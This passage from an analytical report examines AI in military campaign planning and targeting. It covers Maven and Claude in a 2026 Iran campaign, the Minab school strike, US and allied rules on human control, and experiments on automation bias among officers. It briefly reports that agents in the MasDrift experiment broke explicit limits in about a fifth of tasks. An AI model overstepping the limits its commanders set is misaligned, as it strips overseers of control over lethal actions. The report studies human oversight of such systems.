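In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built an AI program to act as the top commander in large computer wargames involving all branches of the armed forces. The program stands in for senior officers, who are too few and too busy to play in every simulation. Its designers limited its memory to make it more like a human commander.

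The AI commander covers more levels of war than most American experiments because it directs a whole simulated campaign. It gives orders only to simulated forces, and the newspaper reported that the program was confined to the laboratory. The newspaper was describing the researchers' own paper, so its report is good evidence that China was working on the idea but weak evidence of how well the commander plans.

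South Korea's published work includes the architecture by Park and colleagues, which is a proposal for a complete chain, not a system in service.

In April 2025 NATO's communications agency announced that it had bought a ready-made system, a version of Maven, for Allied Command Operations, which includes SHAPE, the alliance's strategic headquarters. The announcement listed planning among the system's uses, along with intelligence and targeting. The strongest evidence of what Maven does in war comes from the American campaign against Iran.

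### Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System brings data from many sources into one program. AI makes a first pass through images and flags objects of interest, and analysts review its labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Officers can also plan strikes in Maven by clicking and dragging, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The software therefore mostly supports the link between the operational and tactical levels, where a headquarters turns a list of targets into missions for aircraft and missile crews.

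The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons. Kane and Chaudhry, citing press reports and Pentagon data, write that Central Command used Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

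Accounts differ on what Claude did. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The two accounts may describe the same work in different words, but the difference matters for tracing errors, because ranking targets that people have already approved is a smaller role than proposing new ones.

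Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions. An earlier demonstration makes a large saving in labor plausible. According to Georgetown University's CSET, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. But Cooper was describing his own operation, and the demonstration measured staff numbers, not the outcome of a war.

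These figures measure how quickly the headquarters produced and struck targets, not whether the strikes brought the campaign closer to its aims. In the island example, a staff could sink ten enemy supply boats a day and still fail to land 6,000 tonnes. Reports of Maven's role in Iran concern targeting and are not evidence that Maven wrote the campaign plan or that anyone tested a plan in a simulator.

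Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that, at the tactical level, parts of Palantir's platform can automatically connect a sensor to a weapon once a person has approved the target. This would automate most of the path from approval to attack. In trials, a soldier used a phone or tablet to approve targets and pass on the information. Palantir representatives described what the software can do in May 2026, but their account does not show that American forces used it this way in Iran.

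AI also supported the campaign's logistics. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts worked beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies between theatres, and built dozens of prototype applications during the war. Such tools could eventually provide campaign planners with the data they need on ships, fuel and ammunition. CSET found that getting access to such data was a bigger obstacle to AI decision support than writing the software.

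After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the language model in Maven, the department planned to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's record in Iran therefore partly reflects a model that the department was about to replace. The maps and databases may work as before, but a new model can rank the same targets differently.

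### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that the strike reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children.

A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States was at fault and that outdated target data may have been the cause. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the American role with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. According to Defense One (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, so the building remained a target. The information was about ten or more years out of date.

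The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst saw changes at the site years before the strike, but the analyst's note went unnoticed and the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a different finding by CNN, whose three sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

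Both accounts could be true, but the remedies differ. If the note never reached the people choosing targets, connecting the databases might have saved the school. If officials received general warnings and went ahead anyway, better connections would have changed little, and the military would have needed a rule blocking strikes on targets that no one had recently confirmed. An expiry date on each entry, like the one in Pratt and Franceschini's design for battlefield reports, would enforce such a rule automatically.

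Whether AI contributed is less certain. The New York Times reported that investigators considered the possibility, but Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. They said that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that a reviewer with old information had little reason to doubt the target without comparing old and new images. Software can make that comparison, so AI might have helped prevent the strike if someone had applied it to the existing target list.

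Defense One concluded more broadly that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check it. The strike is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare old and new images of a site, 14 analysts working around the clock could check 1,000 targets in a day. The military also had years before the war to check the building. The error dated from long before the campaign, though speed may have discouraged a final check.

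A simulator that used the same target list would have counted the destruction of the building as a success for the plan. Only a check against newer information could have revealed the error, as with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

These findings come mostly from anonymous officials, and several of the articles repeat each other's reporting. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report in April 2026. An official told CNN that the delay afterwards was because the failures went back years and involved several layers, so they needed further examination. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers said that Central Command had held on to the report since April. The Associated Press (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration had neither formally released any findings nor directly accepted blame. On 13 July, the senators demanded the full, unredacted investigation.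 The public accounts up to then do not establish whether Maven or Claude ranked the school as a target, or what the person who approved the strike could see on the screen.

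## Where people approve plans and how well they check them

People other than the officer who approves a strike could also stop a mistake in an AI planning chain. They can approve the aim given to the strategic model, the simulator's assumptions and scoring, the choice of plan, the authority delegated to tactical systems, and changes to the plan during execution. Which mistakes they catch depends on the information they can see and how long they have to check it.

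### The aim and the simulator

For the island, political leaders would approve a few lines that state the target, the forces and the limits. They can spot a wrong number or a missing limit, and correcting it takes almost no work because nobody has planned anything yet. But they can't tell from the text how the model will interpret it. "Keep the sea route open" could mean escorting convoys past the submarines or sinking every ship that helps the submarines.

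Leaders could test how the model interprets the aim by asking it which of ten sample actions, such as sinking a neutral tanker, the aim permits, and then rewording the aim and asking again. Small changes in wording altered some models' advice on nuclear strikes, so if the answers differ, leaders would have reason to make the aim more explicit.

Reviewers next approve the simulator. They see a list of its assumptions, such as the number of enemy submarines and the reliability of their torpedoes, and the formula it uses to score plans. Naval officers can correct a wrong sonar range but may not notice that mines are missing from the list.

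The scoring formula can determine which plan ranks first. Suppose Plan A lands 6,500 tonnes and loses four ships, while Plan B lands 6,000 tonnes and loses one. If the simulator deducts 100 tonnes for each lost ship, Plan A scores higher, by 6,100 to 5,900. If it deducts 200, Plan B scores higher, by 5,800 to 5,700. A programmer who set the deduction months earlier would in effect have chosen the plan. The commander should therefore either approve the deduction or see how changing it affects the ranking.

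### The choice of plan

A commander choosing a plan will usually see a short ranked list with maps, success rates and expected losses. Experience helps the commander judge these plans, since they may know that a port has silted up or that an ally will not accept a particular route. But the list doesn't show the drafts the software discarded, and a fault in the simulator may have raised the score of every plan on it.

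Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, senior officers asked what purpose the target served but not how anyone had located it. A commander could make a similar mistake by asking whether a plan meets the aim but not why it scored well. For example, the winning plan might succeed mainly because no submarines ever appear in one strait. A naval officer might notice this by reading the record of a few simulated runs, but couldn't tell from the success rate alone.

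### Delegated authority and each use of force

Before a tactical system starts work, an officer approves its limits: where it may act, for how long, against what, with which weapons, and when it has to ask. The officer can narrow limits that are obviously too wide, but can easily underestimate how much a set of limits allows. Suppose a system may attack any submarine within 50 nautical miles of a convoy. At any moment, this covers about 7,900 square nautical miles. Over a straight four-day passage at 12 knots, it covers about 123,000, and a neutral country's submarine could be anywhere in that area. A map of the whole area would make the decision clearer than the phrase "within 50 miles" does.

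An officer deciding whether to let a system fire typically sees a contact on a screen, a label such as "enemy supply boat", and a suggested weapon. The officer may recognise that the boat is moving like a trawler with its nets out, but nobody can find out in a minute or two whether the label comes from a ten-year-old database entry. The screen may also not show how the attack would affect the campaign, for instance by using up the torpedoes intended for convoy 5.

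Official assurances that Agent Network's agents do not select or strike targets on their own apply only to this approval point and do not cover who checks the plan that made a target worth attacking.

### Changes during execution

An officer who approves a change to the plan during execution usually compares the new version with the previous one. This reveals conflicts such as an escort assigned to two convoys, but it can hide a gradual drift from the aim. In the earlier schedule, the fifth convoy reaches the island on day 17. Four one-day delays may each look reasonable, but together they move its arrival to day 21. If the enemy has already sunk another convoy, the island will be short of supplies on day 20, even though an officer approved every change. The officer should therefore compare each revision with the original aim as well as the previous version.

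### What the rules require

US rules focus on weapons rather than plans. The main one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board.

Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes the directive's central requirement as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves room for weapons that attack without a person approving each target. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, criticises the directive as too weak. It also notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

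The Department of Defense also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The controls must clearly show operators the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

A program that only drafts campaign plans falls outside the directive's stated scope because it is not part of a weapon system. Software that chooses targets and directs weapons is harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, although such software can also "select and engage targets". CSIS wants the definition to include any agent that can do this without further human intervention.

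CSIS adds that its change would bring in any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction, a much wider category. A program that assigns targets to drones and launches them fits both descriptions. A planner that only sets the convoys' sailing dates fits the second at most, and if it does, a program that schedules their fuel might too.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the department until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, described the update as still pending in July, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Small Wars Journal said the new version might relax the requirement for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. Congress may also legislate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves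 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved rules, but this does not make them law.

Unlike the directive, the memorandum covers planning tools, because it applies to all AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt. The White House requires this AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. The memorandum doesn't specify a step at which a person must approve a plan. Its clause holding commanders accountable "at every level of command" concerns free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, not whether a plan is sound. A classified annex may contain more.

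Britain's published wording is broader but also vague. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) quotes a 2024 Ministry of Defence report, which says meaningful human control "must always be considered across a system's full lifecycle". A full lifecycle includes design, so the principle could extend to a simulator's scoring formula. But officials can consider human control and still decide that a particular step doesn't need a person's approval. Lushenko notes that people often use "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement" interchangeably, and that it is unclear how to measure either.

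NATO's planning doctrine is more specific about plans, though it is not a rule about AI. It requires the higher commander to approve the outline plan. If that requirement still applies when software drafts the plan, NATO will already have an approval point between the operational and tactical levels.

None of these texts sets a standard for how well a reviewer must check. The closest is a political declaration on military AI, which urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024.

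### In the loop or on the loop

A person in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it, while a person on the loop supervises the system and can intervene. The main argument for moving people onto the loop is speed. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* calls the speed and effectiveness of decisions the most critical capabilities in military operations. Some decisions leave no time for review. If a missile flying at 600 knots appears on a convoy's radar 15 nautical miles away, it will arrive in 90 seconds.

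CSIS adds two practical reasons. A typical drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people for each small drone that hits a target, so flying 1,000 such drones at once could take thousands of people. Drones that depend on an operator also fail when the enemy jams the radio link. A convoy's underwater drones would also have trouble keeping a radio link, because radio barely works under water.

CSIS also warns that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from them, but it says earlier in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. The competitive pressure may therefore be less urgent than the warning implies.

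The usual reply is that generating options faster does not shorten the time a person needs to judge them. A DASH-2 tool produced 6,000 options in an hour. At two minutes each, one officer would need 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days, to review them. A sensible staff would read only the best few, and reading the top three for each of the trial's 20 or so problems would take about two hours. But the software would then have rejected 99 per cent of the options without anyone looking at them.

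Those two hours are far too long for the missile, but they are a small part of the six days that the operational headquarters had in NATO's planning example. Even if an enemy staff skipped its own review and acted two hours sooner, the time gained would be about 2 per cent of a convoy's four-day passage. The speed argument is therefore strong for defending a ship but weak for approving a campaign plan.

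Supervision also takes time. An officer supervising 20 tactical agents, each taking a significant action every ten minutes, would have 120 actions an hour to check. If a proper check takes two minutes, the officer can check 30 of them and has to rely on alarms or limits approved beforehand for the other 90. Someone can also stop an action only if the system reports it early enough.

In an interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre worries that combat could become too fast for people to respond. He asks how anyone could control escalation or end such a war. This is a reason to require human approval for actions that might widen a war, even when the delay has drawbacks. For the convoys, a system might be allowed to shoot down incoming missiles on its own but need permission to attack the airfield they came from.

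Others argue that commanders already work on the loop. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them choose the method. A theatre commander does not approve every turn a convoy makes, for example. On this view, an AI system that acts within the commander's intent should be treated the same way.

One reason is that a statement of intent leaves out a lot. A naval officer with orders to clear the northern route would probably realise that bombing the enemy's home port could widen the war. The agents in the *MasDrift* experiment were given explicit limits, and those in the deepest hierarchies still broke them in about a fifth of tasks. Commanders also learn over months or years how far to trust their subordinates, and can hold them responsible afterwards. An AI system can behave differently after a software update, which makes past experience with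 it less useful.

Mission command therefore supports delegating tasks whose limits people can write down and test, such as steering around reported submarines. It is a weaker argument for delegating decisions that depend on what the commander would want in a situation nobody foresaw.

People make fatal mistakes too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his service with a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement over autonomous weapons, but his title is a reminder that such judgement can fail. People who approve plans also make errors, and researchers have begun to measure how often.

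### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents have resulted from trusting automation too much and from trusting it too little. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

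Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: the US, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the UK. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and parts of the picture were hidden. In most rounds they then received advice that was said to come from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

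People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they come to know more.

The results only partly support that conclusion, because the study counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, since they got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Few people were at the expert end of the scale, with only 25 answering both questions about AI correctly.

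Kahn and colleagues later separated good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were also aged 25 or younger and had attended university:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
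| The same, share of easier rounds in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The third row is more useful for judging a reviewer, because only wrong advice tests whether the reviewer catches errors. The cadets also considered the stated quality of the source, switching nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested.

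Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't show this. The civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, and the cadets had chosen a military career and volunteered for the survey. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, but could not adjust for every other difference between the groups.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would mean that distrust was far more common than excessive trust. This figure is probably misleading. It rests on 516 cadet rounds, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so the cadets would have had about this many easier rounds with AI advice in total:

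236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The 45 per cent therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer, so the cadet had no reason to change it.

An officer reviewing a campaign plan has hours, while someone identifying an aircraft has seconds, but the officer has no answer key, and many faults in plans are omissions, as in *MA-Bench*. Kahn and colleagues could measure only whether people accepted a wrong suggestion, not whether they noticed something the AI had left out. These experiments therefore don't show how often an officer would notice that a plan omits the ban on attacking home ports.

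Better AI planners may make reviewers less careful. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 3 per cent of plans are faulty and an officer reviews three a day, a faulty one appears about every 11 days, and by then the officer may have stopped looking closely.

A headquarters could measure how well its officers check plans by slipping plans with known faults into the queue during exercises. If officers caught 40 of 50 planted faults, their estimated catch rate would be 80 per cent, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Knowing that some plans contained planted faults might also keep officers alert.

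### What officers say about trusting AI

Surveys of more senior officers measure their opinions, not their decisions. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary AI technologies with randomly chosen features. Lushenko converted the ratings, which ranged from strong distrust to strong trust, to a scale from 0 to 1.

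Average trust was 0.68 when people and AI shared control and 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous, a difference of about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. Precision had a similar effect, with trust at 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least. Civilian deaths mattered much more, and trust dropped to 0.47 for the technologies that killed the most civilians. Officers also trusted fully autonomous AI less when it was used to carry out strikes. One officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95 per cent accurate if no person could be held accountable.

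The paper presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers read about a new technology that the US Army uses against a major enemy, on the ground, in the air or in space, for purposes such as strikes or intelligence collection. Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes the same survey as a study of trust in AI on the battlefield, which fits the questions better. He argues that officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level of war, but also suggests that other researchers test this with scenarios about strategic decisions. An officer could reasonably trust a precise drone and distrust a model that recommends war aims, or the reverse.

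The sample is also small. The Modern War Institute article puts it at nearly 100 officers and notes that they do not represent the US military as a whole. A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at civilian universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and more readily accepted less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

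Officers' stated trust in AI may not predict how they act. Lushenko notes that his survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. A tired officer who distrusts AI may still accept its plan because checking it would take an hour. In the Army War College wargame, players used AI even though the organisers had advised against it.

In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues measured both attitudes and behaviour, which allows a more direct comparison. Participants' stated views of AI did not significantly predict who would follow its wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn did find a link between trust and switching answers in their much larger study, but they counted switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. A headquarters that wants to know which officers will catch a bad plan would do better to test them with some bad plans than to ask how much they trust AI.
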